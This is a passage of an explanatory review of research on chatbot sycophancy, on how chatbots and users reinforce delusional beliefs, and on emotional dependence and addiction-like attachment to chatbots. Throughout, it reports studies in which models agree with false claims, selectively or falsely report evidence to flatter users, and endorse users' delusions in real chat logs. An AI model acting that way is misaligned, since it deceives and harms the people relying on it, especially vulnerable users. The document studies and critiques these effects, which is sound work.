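Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak and found it was often strongest where the user was right. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer had a 23.4-point advantage in the Chatbot Arena dataset but a 2.3-point disadvantage in Community Alignment. The researchers conclude that the results weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because people generally like agreement.

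A weak preference in the data can still have a large effect. Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two sets, close to the 60% in the illustration above. Even the 52.5% in the third set would turn an even split into about 73 to 27 under the same strong tuning. Real answers differ in many other ways, so these figures aren't forecasts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any models on the human comparisons, so they can't show how much sycophancy the preference would produce.

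Removing obviously sycophantic examples from the training data may not be enough to prevent sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes models that became sycophantic after training on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer was slightly less likely to agree with the user. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was the preferred one 10.6% of the time. The researchers suggest that the signal may be spread thinly across many examples.

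Replacing human raters with an AI judge may not solve the problem either. Shapira and colleagues see some promise in that approach, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that marking criteria written by an AI can reward sycophancy. They asked Claude Opus to write criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony gave credit to replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team then trained a small Llama model against criteria for 20 values, and against opposite criteria for comparison. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original criteria and 36.9% with the opposite ones. It was higher with the original criteria for all 20 values, but the effect was small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. When they picked 20 values at random, the original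 criteria led to more inappropriate agreement for some values and less for others.

Some of the agreement comes from memory rather than training. Many assistants store notes about a user and add them to later conversations. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before that user's message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Maurich Novelli and colleagues mention memory as a separate way in which a chatbot adapts to its user, but they name only training when they say what causes sycophancy.

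The JMIR paper is right that sycophancy is not a random glitch, since several experiments now show that changing how a model is trained changes how much it agrees with users. But rewards for warmth are only one of the causes, and the paper makes their link to sycophancy sound more settled than it is. Sycophancy can also be an unwanted side effect of training. Ibrahim and colleagues told GPT-4o to preserve the facts in its replies, but the models trained on those replies still became less accurate.

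Without a profile, the 14 models in the Meta study agreed inappropriately with between 0.18% and 47.88% of the test messages. All of them had some form of commercial training, so a company evidently can train a model that rarely agrees inappropriately.

### What developers have changed

In the best-known failure, OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o after a few days because it had made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. OpenAI also acknowledged that the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", which is closer to overvalidation than to factual errors. *OpenAI's Latest Tech Report*, an article about the episode, says the company promised to change its training and the model's standing instructions, add safeguards for honesty, let more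 users test models before release, and expand its own evaluations.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported large reductions in sycophancy. In preliminary tests of GPT-5 on real traffic, it fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users, according to Wizwand's benchmark listing *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*. Anthropic's three Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower for sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1, according to the online claim check *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026). These are relative reductions on each company's own measures, so they don't show how often the chatbots still agree when they shouldn't, or how the two companies compare.

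OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, the company cut the number of replies to people in distress that fell short of its standards. The reduction was 65–80%. This matters a good deal for the users in the JMIR paper, but the figure shouldn't be added to the others because a reply can fall short without being sycophantic.

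In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, one of the 14 models in the Meta study. Sonnet 5 also gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, the company's term for replies that are overly discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A chatbot that objected to every plan would score well on a crude sycophancy test but would be little help to someone who is struggling. Developers need to measure both failures, because trying to fix one can make the other worse.

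Губайловский's Russian news report *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* describes less encouraging results from outside the companies. A Stanford study examined how known weaknesses of language models changed over the years. Nearly half disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three grew stronger, including agreeing with users. This need not contradict the companies, since a long-term trend across many models can differ from the change between two versions of one product.

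An October 2026 study of dental and facial scans and case descriptions, *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, also found that chatbots were easy to sway. Without any hint, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude gave the right diagnosis 54–65% of the time. A misleading suggestion lowered their accuracy by 8 to 14.5 percentage points. When the misleading suggestion was presented as authoritative, accuracy fell by 19 to 32.5 points, with ChatGPT dropping from 57.5% to 28.5%. Some of that may be reasonable deference, because a chatbot that is wrong in four cases in ten has good reason to listen to an expert, though in this test the expert was wrong.

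The Meta study contains a more worrying result for people with fixed false beliefs. The 14 models agreed inappropriately more often when the test message suggested that the user was not open to disagreement. The average rate was 34% for these messages, compared with 14% when the user seemed open to it.

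## How user and chatbot reinforce each other's beliefs

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his colleagues went to lunch without him and that it felt deliberate, and the chatbot replies that this does sound like a pattern. He comes back with two more incidents that seem to fit. The chatbot's next reply builds on a conversation that now contains more suspicion. His messages and the chatbot's replies have both become more suspicious, without any new information about the lunch.

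The JMIR paper describes a feedback loop between user and chatbot. Dohnány and colleagues had described this loop in more detail in March 2026 and compared it to *folie à deux*, a psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. In their view, the chatbot produces text that fits the role the conversation has given it, without believing anything.

### Two beliefs that grow together

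In their account, the loop strengthens both the harmful belief, such as the man's suspicion of his colleagues, and his belief that the chatbot is a friend or has a mind. Someone who sees the chatbot as a loyal friend will find it harder to notice when its replies deserve scepticism. He may also see less of other people, including anyone who could have told him that the lunch was planned at the last minute.

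People can also convince themselves of strange beliefs on social media, but *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) points out that influence there is largely one way, from the feed to the user, whereas a chatbot and its user influence each other.

Dohnány and colleagues expect the loop to affect some people more than others. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, so a few validating replies may influence them more. Socially anxious people may prefer talking to a chatbot because it can't reject them, and then lose chances to check their fears against other people's reactions.

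The researchers acknowledge that they found little direct evidence for the second half of the loop, in which seeing a chatbot as human makes people easier to sway. In one study they cite, people's beliefs shifted more when they thought the chatbot was intelligent, while how conscious they thought it was mattered less. This fits poorly with the JMIR paper's view that the emotional relationship is central to the danger. A user might adopt a chatbot's errors simply because it seems to know a lot.

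Dohnány and colleagues tested the first half by simulating 300 conversations about the missed lunch. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played users with different levels of paranoia, and a second played the chatbot in one of six styles, from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. A third copy scored each message for paranoia from 1 to 10. More paranoia in a user's message predicted more in the chatbot's next one (a coefficient of 0.450), and more in the chatbot's message predicted more in the user's next one (0.374). Both estimates allow for how paranoid each side had already been.

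Because GPT-4o-mini wrote both sides and scored the results, the experiment mostly shows how that model continues a suspicious conversation. Two of the researchers have seen similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis or mania in British clinics, but Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative. Three of the nine researchers declare jobs at companies that make chatbots, one at Microsoft AI and two at Google DeepMind.

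### A perfect reasoner and a flattering bot

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested whether the loop affects only people who reason badly. They simulated a user who makes no reasoning errors and follows Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to revise a belief in light of evidence.

The simulated user wants to settle a yes-or-no question. The paper's example is whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and in the simulation the truth is that they are safe. She starts undecided, at 50%. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

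1. The user states an opinion, which she draws at random according to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately collects two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. The bot reports one piece. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, even if the bot has to make it up.
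4. The user updates her belief, on the assumption that the bot is impartial.

The sycophancy rate is the chance that a reply is sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues tried 11 rates from 0 to 1 and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood at any point.

The arithmetic is simple. A report of danger has a probability of 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe, so it multiplies the user's odds in favour of danger by (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5. A report of safety divides them by 1.5. Only the difference between the two counts matters:

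| Reports of danger minus reports of safety | Odds of danger | Confidence in danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 4 | 5.1 to 1 | 84% |
| 8 | 25.6 to 1 | 96% |
| 11 | 86.5 to 1 | 98.9% |
| 12 | 129.7 to 1 | 99.2% |

A confidence of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, which the user passes at a lead of 12. No single reply moves her far, but the surer she is, the more often she voices the same opinion and the more often a sycophantic bot confirms it. At 60% confidence she voices it three times in five, and at 84% about five times in six. The bot would have pushed her just as hard towards the truth if she had happened to lean that way early on, because it does not favour any particular belief.

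With an impartial bot, spirals are very rare. Evidence favors the falsehood only 2/5 of the time, so by the standard formula for a random walk, the chance that it ever leads by 12 is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. With a fully sycophantic bot, the rate of spirals is 50%, because the bot's replies carry no information about vaccines and the user is equally likely to become certain of the truth or the falsehood. Chandra and colleagues write that the first opinion she voices decides which one she ends up believing. That is slightly too strong, since after one confirmation she is only 60% confident and has a 40% chance of saying the opposite next time, which would return her to her starting point.

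Between those extremes the rate climbs steadily, and even a bot that flatters in one reply out of ten causes significantly more spirals than an impartial one. The researchers also tried a bot that made up evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused spirals too, but fewer than the flattering bot at every rate. This comparison is the most useful in the paper because it separates the harm done by false information from the extra harm done by the feedback loop between user and bot.

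### Truthful bots and warned users

Chandra and colleagues then tested two obvious remedies. The first was to stop the bot from making things up. A sycophantic bot that tells only the truth can still choose which of its two pieces of evidence to mention. When the user says vaccines are dangerous, at least one piece supports her 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). When she says they are safe, at least one supports her 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²), so the bot can back the true belief more often than the false one.

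Restricting the bot to true statements helps a great deal. The paper shows the rates only as a curve, but its settings imply that a truthful bot that always flatters would cause a spiral in at most about 15% of conversations, compared with 50% for one that can lie. Even when only a tenth of its replies are sycophantic, a truthful bot still causes spirals significantly more often than an impartial one. It can mislead users by choosing which facts to report, for example by mentioning every allergic reaction and none of the large safety studies.

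The second remedy was to warn the user that the bot may be sycophantic. She doesn't know how often it is, so she estimates its sycophancy rate and the safety of vaccines together during the conversation. This works even better than the first remedy. According to the trade site PPC Land, the chart scale for warned users stops at 1.5%, while the scale for unwarned users runs to 60%. The warned user's risk is still significantly above the impartial baseline for sycophancy rates from 0.1 to 0.5. It starts to decline at about 0.6, because constant flattery is easy to spot.

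Once she works out that the bot flatters nearly all the time, she stops believing it and stays close to 50% sure that vaccines are safe. She avoids the delusion but never learns that they are safe.

Combining the remedies worked less well than warning users alone. The truthful sycophant misled warned users more often than the lying one did, probably because carefully chosen facts look more like honest reporting than inventions do. Both still misled warned users far less often than unwarned users.

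The warned user's risk is so small for a mathematical reason. If someone starts undecided and has an accurate picture of how their source behaves, they can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about one case in 99, averaged over the kinds of source they consider possible, however cleverly the information is selected. The unwarned user does so badly because she is wrong about the bot. She is "ideal" only in how she calculates, which the paper's title rather hides. The large effect occurs when a perfect reasoner trusts a flattering bot, while one who has heard about flattery is only slightly worse off than one with an impartial bot.

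Real warnings may work less well. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people who noticed a chatbot's flattery became more sceptical, while others accepted or even liked it. Two men whose delusional spirals received wide press coverage came to suspect their chatbots of flattery but carried on.

Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, extended the model by having the user talk to a friend afterwards. In 120,465 simulated runs, a warning again cut the user's delusion rate, from roughly 45% to almost nothing when sycophancy was high. But the warned user's conversations with the bot still shifted the friend's beliefs 85–95% as much as an unwarned user's did. Konigsberg's explanation is that a warned user's remaining bias sounds moderate, so the friend has no reason to question it.

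That finding depends heavily on how Konigsberg measures "contagion". The measure counts any difference between what the friend believes and what the friend would have believed if the user had talked to an impartial bot. A warned user who has learned nothing has less truth to pass on, and this counts as contagion even if she passes on no falsehood. The measure therefore combines two different harms, leaving a friend uninformed and misleading them.

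### From the model to people

The simulation gives good reason to believe that misplaced trust combined with selective evidence is enough to cause a spiral into false certainty. A person can fall into one without being stupid, already mentally ill or prone to wishful thinking.

The simulation can't show how often this happens to people. Chandra and colleagues argue that if their ideal user is vulnerable, everyone else must be too, because no real person is more robust than she is. This is partly reasonable, since people have biases that she lacks. But people also talk to their families, read the news, get bored, and often ignore what a chatbot tells them, all of which help protect them. The ideal user discusses one question for up to 100 rounds with no other source of information and gives every reply its full weight.

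She also starts with no opinion. Someone who began 95% sure that vaccines were safe would become 99% sure of the opposite only after misleading replies outnumbered the others by 19. The researchers confirm that a firmer starting belief in the truth lowers the rates but doesn't change the pattern.

What counts as a realistic sycophancy rate is also uncertain. Chandra and colleagues suggest 50–70% for leading models, based on a 2025 test called SycEval. Other researchers report that in this test the models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases but abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7%. The questions were about mathematics and medicine, so neither figure is much evidence of how a chatbot answers someone who thinks his colleagues are plotting against him.

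The Decoder covered the study in *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*. The headline overstates the study, since the researchers ran simulations and didn't prove a theorem. The article itself is more careful and notes that it is unknown how often such spirals really happen.

A different model suggests that weak feedback may do no lasting harm. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, describe belief as a balance between two forces. The user naturally drifts back towards uncertainty at a rate set by a number r, while feedback of strength a pushes any existing leaning further. For a user with no initial bias, the leaning H changes at the rate

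aH − r(eᴴ − e⁻ᴴ)

When H is small, this is close to (a − 2r)H, so a small leaning fades if a is less than 2r. If a is greater than 2r, the leaning grows until the user settles firmly on one side or the other.

The feedback strength is how strongly the chatbot echoes the user multiplied by how much the user responds to flattery. As an example with invented numbers, suppose r is 0.5, so that the threshold is 1. An echo of 0.8 and a responsiveness of 1.5 give a feedback strength of 1.2, which is enough to trap the user. If the user becomes half as responsive, it falls to 0.6 and the leaning fades. In this model, strong and genuine outside evidence can also free someone who is already trapped. Ghosh and colleagues didn't fit their equations to any human data, so nobody knows where the threshold lies for a real person, or whether there is one.

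Experiments with people are more informative, but their results conflict. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) gave 557 people a classic puzzle in which they had to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. A chatbot supplied further examples over three rounds. The rule was that all the numbers were even. Someone who guesses "add two each time" will feel vindicated by 8, 10, 12. They will learn much more from 2, 8, 14, which follows the rule but doesn't fit their guess.

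When the chatbot showed random sequences that fitted the rule, 29.5% of participants found it, and participants' confidence in their guesses fell by an average of 57 points out of 100. When GPT-5.1 chose the examples itself, without any instruction to flatter, only 5.9% found the rule, and confidence rose by about 5 points. This is close to Chandra's truthful sycophant, because examples can satisfy the real rule without exposing the user's mistake. More people dropped out before the final confidence rating in the random condition than in the others, which makes the comparison of confidence less exact but is unlikely to account for the whole gap. The experiment also used a number puzzle, which is very different from a belief that somebody cares about.

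Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found the opposite with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, from investing money to sharing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or didn't, and then decided. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, because it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning. Yet the chat moved people away from their initial leanings, by 0.22 standard deviations on average. Of 249 experts asked to predict the result, 82.3% expected the chat to push people further toward their initial leanings.

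When the researchers instructed the chatbot to flatter more, that 29-point bias rose to 59 points and the moderating effect shrank. But even this version did not make choices significantly more polarised than having no chat, probably because a biased adviser can still tell people things they hadn't thought of. Participants' accuracy improved on questions with a right answer, and they found the more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable.

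The two experiments probably had different results because of what the chatbot left out. In the number puzzle, it controlled all the evidence, so the participant couldn't see the missing examples. In the decision study, its replies included some arguments on the other side. Chandra's sycophantic bot reports one fact at a time and picks the most flattering, so it resembles the puzzle more than an ordinary request for advice. A long conversation about a private theory might also resemble the puzzle if nobody else is there to object, but neither experiment tested such a conversation.

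The same back-and-forth that can entrench a false belief can also weaken it, depending on what the chatbot contributes. In *Just the Facts* (2026), dialogues with AI lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories. One of its studies used three-round conversations with GPT-5.2.

### Measuring influence in real conversations

An experiment that tried to make people delusional could settle whether users and chatbots reinforce each other's beliefs, but no ethics committee would allow it. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) instead analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had shown delusional thinking. The same team describes these logs in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026). A language model labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion, defined as an impossible or extremely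 implausible idea that the writer seemed to hold in earnest.

The researchers built a statistical model to test whether the chatbots had influenced the users or merely echoed them. The model has four pathways, because a delusional message from either the user or the chatbot can make both the sender's and the other's later messages more delusional. The effects of these messages add up and fade over time.

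Two numbers describe each pathway. The strength is the size of the push before it starts to fade, in log-odds, a scale on which adding 0.7 roughly doubles the odds that a message will be delusional. The half-life is the number of turns it takes for half the push to disappear, counting only the turns of the side under influence. After n turns, what remains is:

strength × 0.5^(n ÷ half-life)

Mehta and colleagues have revised the paper since it first appeared in April 2026. One important estimate, the strength of the user's influence on the chatbot, differs between versions, so the table gives both values. The other estimates barely differ.

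| Pathway | Strength | Half-life in turns |
|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 or 2.57 | 0.46 or 0.47 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.27 | 0.80 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| User to themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 |

On either estimate, the user pushes the chatbot harder than the chatbot pushes the user, but the user's push fades faster. Less than a quarter of it survives each turn, whereas about 42% of the chatbot's does. The formula gives these remaining pushes:

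| Turns later | User to chatbot, from 5.68 | User to chatbot, from 2.57 | Chatbot to user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The chatbot's initially weaker influence therefore overtakes the user's at the second or third turn, depending on the version. By then both are small. For a typical participant, a delusional message from the chatbot raises the chance that the user's next message will be delusional from about 5% to 9%, and three turns later the effect has nearly gone. Summed over all later turns, the chatbot's influence on the user is about 0.9, compared with 1.6 or 0.8 for the user's influence on the chatbot. The estimates support the finding that the chatbot's influence lasts longer, but this doesn't mean that one chatbot message has a larger total effect than one user message.

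Across all the conversations, chatbots influenced users somewhat more on average than users influenced chatbots (0.38 against 0.25 in the version with the lower estimate), partly because the chatbots sent more than twice as many delusional messages.

The chatbot's influence on itself was the strongest, averaging 1.08. A language model tends to stay consistent with its own earlier replies. Each message has a modest effect, but it fades slowly enough for the effects of successive messages to add up. Based on the average estimates, a chatbot that has endorsed a delusion in a long run of replies would do so again about 80% of the time, even without further encouragement from the user, compared with about 7% if there were no earlier delusional messages.

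This is missing from Chandra's model, where the simulated bot responds only to the user's latest opinion. It also suggests that a chatbot needs to be able to do more than disagree with a user's first strange claim. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after it has sent a harmful message, which the usual tests with simulated users don't measure.

To test whether influence ran both ways, the researchers removed the chatbot-to-user pathway from their model and fitted it again. The one-way model described the conversations much less well, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance. What the chatbot had just written therefore helped predict what the user would write next, beyond what the user's own earlier messages could predict. This is evidence against the idea that these chatbots were only echoing their users.

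The messages came from only 19 people, so the estimates are less certain than one would expect from the number of messages. The lower estimate of the user's influence on the chatbot is 2.57, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.16 to 8.31. Because this interval includes zero, the data don't establish that the average effect is positive, although the text of the paper describes all four pathways as significant. The chatbot-to-user estimate is much more precise, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.55.

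The 19 people were also an unusual group. Most came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them, and others through contacts in the media. Ten had mainly used GPT-4o, one had used GPT-5, and the researchers don't know which model the other eight used. The study therefore can't show how often conversations go badly or whether newer chatbots behave similarly.

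The labels are another weak point. When the language model labelled a user's message as delusional, a majority of the three human raters agreed only 67% of the time, compared with 75% for chatbot messages. The raters often disagreed among themselves too. The model also received the three previous messages as context. If a delusional message made it more likely to label the next one as delusional, some of the apparent influence between user and chatbot would come from the labelling, and the paper's figures can't rule this out.

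Finally, the model relies on the order of events, which doesn't rule out a confounder. Suppose a man who hasn't slept for two days turns the conversation to his theory of the universe. His messages and the chatbot's may both sound delusional for the next hour, and the shared topic could appear in the model as influence. The logs also don't show what would have happened if the chatbot had disagreed. He might have dropped the theory, or he might have kept believing it, since contradicting a psychotic patient's delusion is not an effective remedy, as Mehta and colleagues note.

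## Emotional dependence and whether it is an addiction

People can also become attached to a chatbot that never changes any of their beliefs, because feeling understood is enough to bring them back. Maurich Novelli and colleagues warn of "addiction-like attachment", a phrase that combines two ideas psychologists usually keep separate. Most people are attached to a parent, a partner or a dog and are usually better off for it, whereas an addiction is harmful by definition.

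### The signs of addiction and the signs of attachment

Compulsive use of AI could share five features with recognised addictions, according to Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*. With a chatbot, they might look like this:

| Feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Preoccupation | Thinking about the chatbot all through a lesson or a meeting |
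| Loss of control | Meaning to chat for ten minutes and stopping at 3 a.m., night after night |
| Tolerance | Needing longer or more intense chats to get the same comfort |
| Withdrawal | Becoming anxious or irritable when cutting down |
| Use despite harm | Carrying on after it has cost a job or a relationship |

Long hours of use are not among the listed signs of addiction. Someone who talks to a companion app for three hours every evening but forgets about it on holiday shows little sign of addiction.

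Attachment has its own markers, and the JMIR paper names three. Like a small child with a parent, an attached person seeks the other's company, turns to them for comfort when upset (psychologists call this using someone as a safe haven), and feels distress when separated from them.

The two lists share only one item, distress at being without a chatbot. This distress could be withdrawal or what people feel when they miss someone, and much of the argument about addiction depends on which it is. Kelly and colleagues treat dependency on a chatbot as separate from both grief and addiction-like use, and note that "generative AI addiction" is not a formal diagnosis.

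Researchers have found signs of attachment fairly easily. Harvard D3 describes a study in which Replika users rated their relationship with their companion as closer than any human relationship except one with a family member. Users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships.

The evidence for addiction comes mostly from what users write about themselves. Matt Namvarpour and colleagues analysed 318 posts by teenagers and found accounts of conflict, withdrawal and relapse, according to Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots*. Many described chatbot use that began as helpful or harmless but later became a struggle to step away from. Karen Shen, a doctoral student at the University of British Columbia, led another study that found addictive patterns in some users. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that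 the researchers partly blame design, because a chatbot can grant almost any request instantly.

The accounts of relapse matter most, because failing to quit is close to what clinicians mean by loss of control. But teenagers whose chatbot use causes no trouble have little reason to post about it, so the posts can't show how common the problem is. Researchers who sort posts using a list of addiction symptoms may also label a post "withdrawal" when the writer simply misses a character.

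Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, describe a patient who began confiding in a chatbot, a 30-year-old software developer with a small child and an unhappy marriage. Over several months, her use grew from occasional to several hours a day, often late at night. She slept badly, spoke less to her husband and eventually developed psychosis. Treuer and Incze suggest that such escalating use may reflect something like tolerance, which means needing more of something to get the same effect. That is possible, but her hours could also have grown because her life was getting harder.

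### A month of talking to ChatGPT

The 28-day trial in which people became keener to discuss personal issues with AI also measured dependence. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned the 981 participants to one of nine conditions. Each condition paired a type of conversation (open-ended, personal or non-personal) with a version of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice). For example, participants might be prompted to discuss what they were most grateful for in the personal conditions, or how historical events shaped technology in the non-personal ones.

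The researchers scored emotional dependence from 1 to 5, based on participants' distress at being separated from the chatbot and their sense of needing it. They separately measured "problematic use", meaning excessive and compulsive use with harmful consequences. After the first week, the average scores were 1.45 for dependence and 1.20 for problematic use, both near the bottom of the scale.

By the end, the conditions differed slightly. These estimates allow for participants' earlier scores and for how many minutes a day they used the chatbot:

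| Comparison | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice against text | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice against text | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal against open-ended topics | −0.06 | −0.03 |

All of these differences are the opposite of what one would expect from the JMIR paper's argument. Dependence was lower with a more human-sounding chatbot and with more personal conversation. The personal conversations had also made people more willing to confide in AI, so this willingness can evidently rise without a rise in distress at being without the chatbot.

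The figures in the table are adjusted for minutes of use, so they are not simply the effects of random assignment. Participants chose how long to talk, and the version they were given affected that choice. They averaged 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 4.35 with text. If an engaging voice makes people dependent by keeping them talking, a comparison between people with equal minutes will miss part of the effect.

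Longer daily use was correlated with more dependence (a coefficient of 0.10) and more problematic use (0.04). Causation could easily run in both directions, because people who feel they need a chatbot will spend longer with it. Among people who talked for longer, non-personal conversations were also associated with more dependence, so heavy use is not obviously safe even for someone who sticks to topics like work and history.

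The JMIR paper instead cites the trial's finding that people who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more social attraction to it (saw it as a friend), were more dependent on it. The coefficients for dependence were 0.13 for trust and 0.04 for social attraction, and those for problematic use were 0.05 and 0.02. Fang and colleagues asked about trust and attraction only at the end of the month, so a participant might have come to trust the chatbot because they already relied on it. They say these findings generate hypotheses rather than test them.

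The trial also provides a rough test of the idea that overvalidation increases dependence. An automated classifier found that ChatGPT validated users' feelings in 15.5% of its messages in text, 10.7% in the engaging voice and 8.7% in the neutral voice. Text users had the highest dependence scores, which fits the idea. But the engaging voice validated feelings more often than the neutral one, and its users were, if anything, slightly less dependent.

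The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT at all makes people dependent. It is also a weak test of addiction because participants talked to ChatGPT for an average of only 5.32 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour.

### Wanting a chatbot while liking it less

Addiction researchers distinguish between liking something (the pleasure it gives) and wanting it (the drive to have it again). The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes long after they stop giving much pleasure. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot designed to befriend people can separate wanting from liking in the same way.

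They needed a way to vary friendliness as precisely as a dose of medicine. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and the researchers trained a "steering vector", a pattern of changes to those numbers that makes replies more relationship-seeking. They added the vector while the model was running:

steered state = original state + λ × vector

At λ = 0 the model, Llama-3.1-70B, behaved as usual. At λ = 1 its replies included jokes, expressions of emotion, claims to have had experiences and expressions of interest in the relationship. At λ = −1 its replies were cold and formal.

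In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions of a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether participants discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

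This table shows how much higher the relationship-seeking versions scored than the relationship-avoiding ones in the main trial, on 100-point scales:

| Measure | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 |
| Likeable | 5.4 |
| Helpful | 0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | 2.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |

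The difference between the friendly and cold chatbots shrank for liking but grew for wanting. In the first session, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points, because they found the friendly versions slightly less engaging than before and the cold ones more so. Sadness at the end of conversations, which the researchers used as their main measure of wanting, rose in every group and rose faster with the friendly versions. People also felt less understood as the weeks went on, and this feeling declined faster with the friendly versions.

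Kirk and colleagues randomised how warm the chatbot was, so their study is better evidence for the JMIR paper's concern than the correlation the paper cites. Warmth caused people to feel more attached and to want more AI companionship, but it did not make the chatbot more useful to them.

The "wanting" was fairly mild, though. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot, so part of it may have been ordinary sadness that something was ending. People can feel that without craving more.

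The researchers also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen:

| Pattern over the month | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Liked it more, wanted it more | 45.2% |
| Liked it less, wanted it less | 18.1% |
| Liked it more, wanted it less | 13.8% |
| Liked it less, wanted it more | 23.0% |

They describe the last group as showing signs of "dependency formation". For every 23 people given a friendly chatbot instead of a cold one, they expect one more to fall into this group, which implies a rise from roughly 21% to 25%. Among people who had a friendly chatbot and also discussed personal matters, they expect one more for every 11, or roughly 27% compared with 18% of people who had neither.

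The classification depends on the direction in which two ratings moved, so a person could land in the last group by feeling somewhat sadder at the end and somewhat less entertained. About a fifth of the people with cold chatbots landed there too. The increase is evidence that design matters, but the category is much broader than any clinical idea of dependence, so the result doesn't mean that a quarter of users became addicted.

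Liking, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a friendliness of around λ = 0.5, and people reacted less well to the friendliest version. The researchers scored 100 models on the same scale and found that the median model released in 2025 corresponded to λ = 0.28, so ordinary assistants were already fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment. A company could increase attachment by making its assistant a little warmer, without selling it as a companion.

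Participants clearly noticed when the chatbot remembered them and saw it as slightly more of a friend, but its memory had no effect on most outcomes. This is some evidence against Shi and colleagues' argument that remembering past conversations speeds up attachment, at least over a month.

Kirk and colleagues also measured behaviour by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the trial, and 44% did. People who had used it for a month had about twice the odds of saying goodbye as people who had used it once. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

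The researchers see differences between this dependence and addiction. In most addictions a larger dose makes dependence worse, but their participants resisted the largest dose. Severe addiction also involves continuing despite harm, whereas four weeks of friendly AI had no discernible effect on mental health. They think displacement may be a better description, since chatting takes time away from healthier activities. Because they set the length and timing of the conversations, their trial could not show whether anyone would have lost control of their use.

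### Trying to leave a companion app

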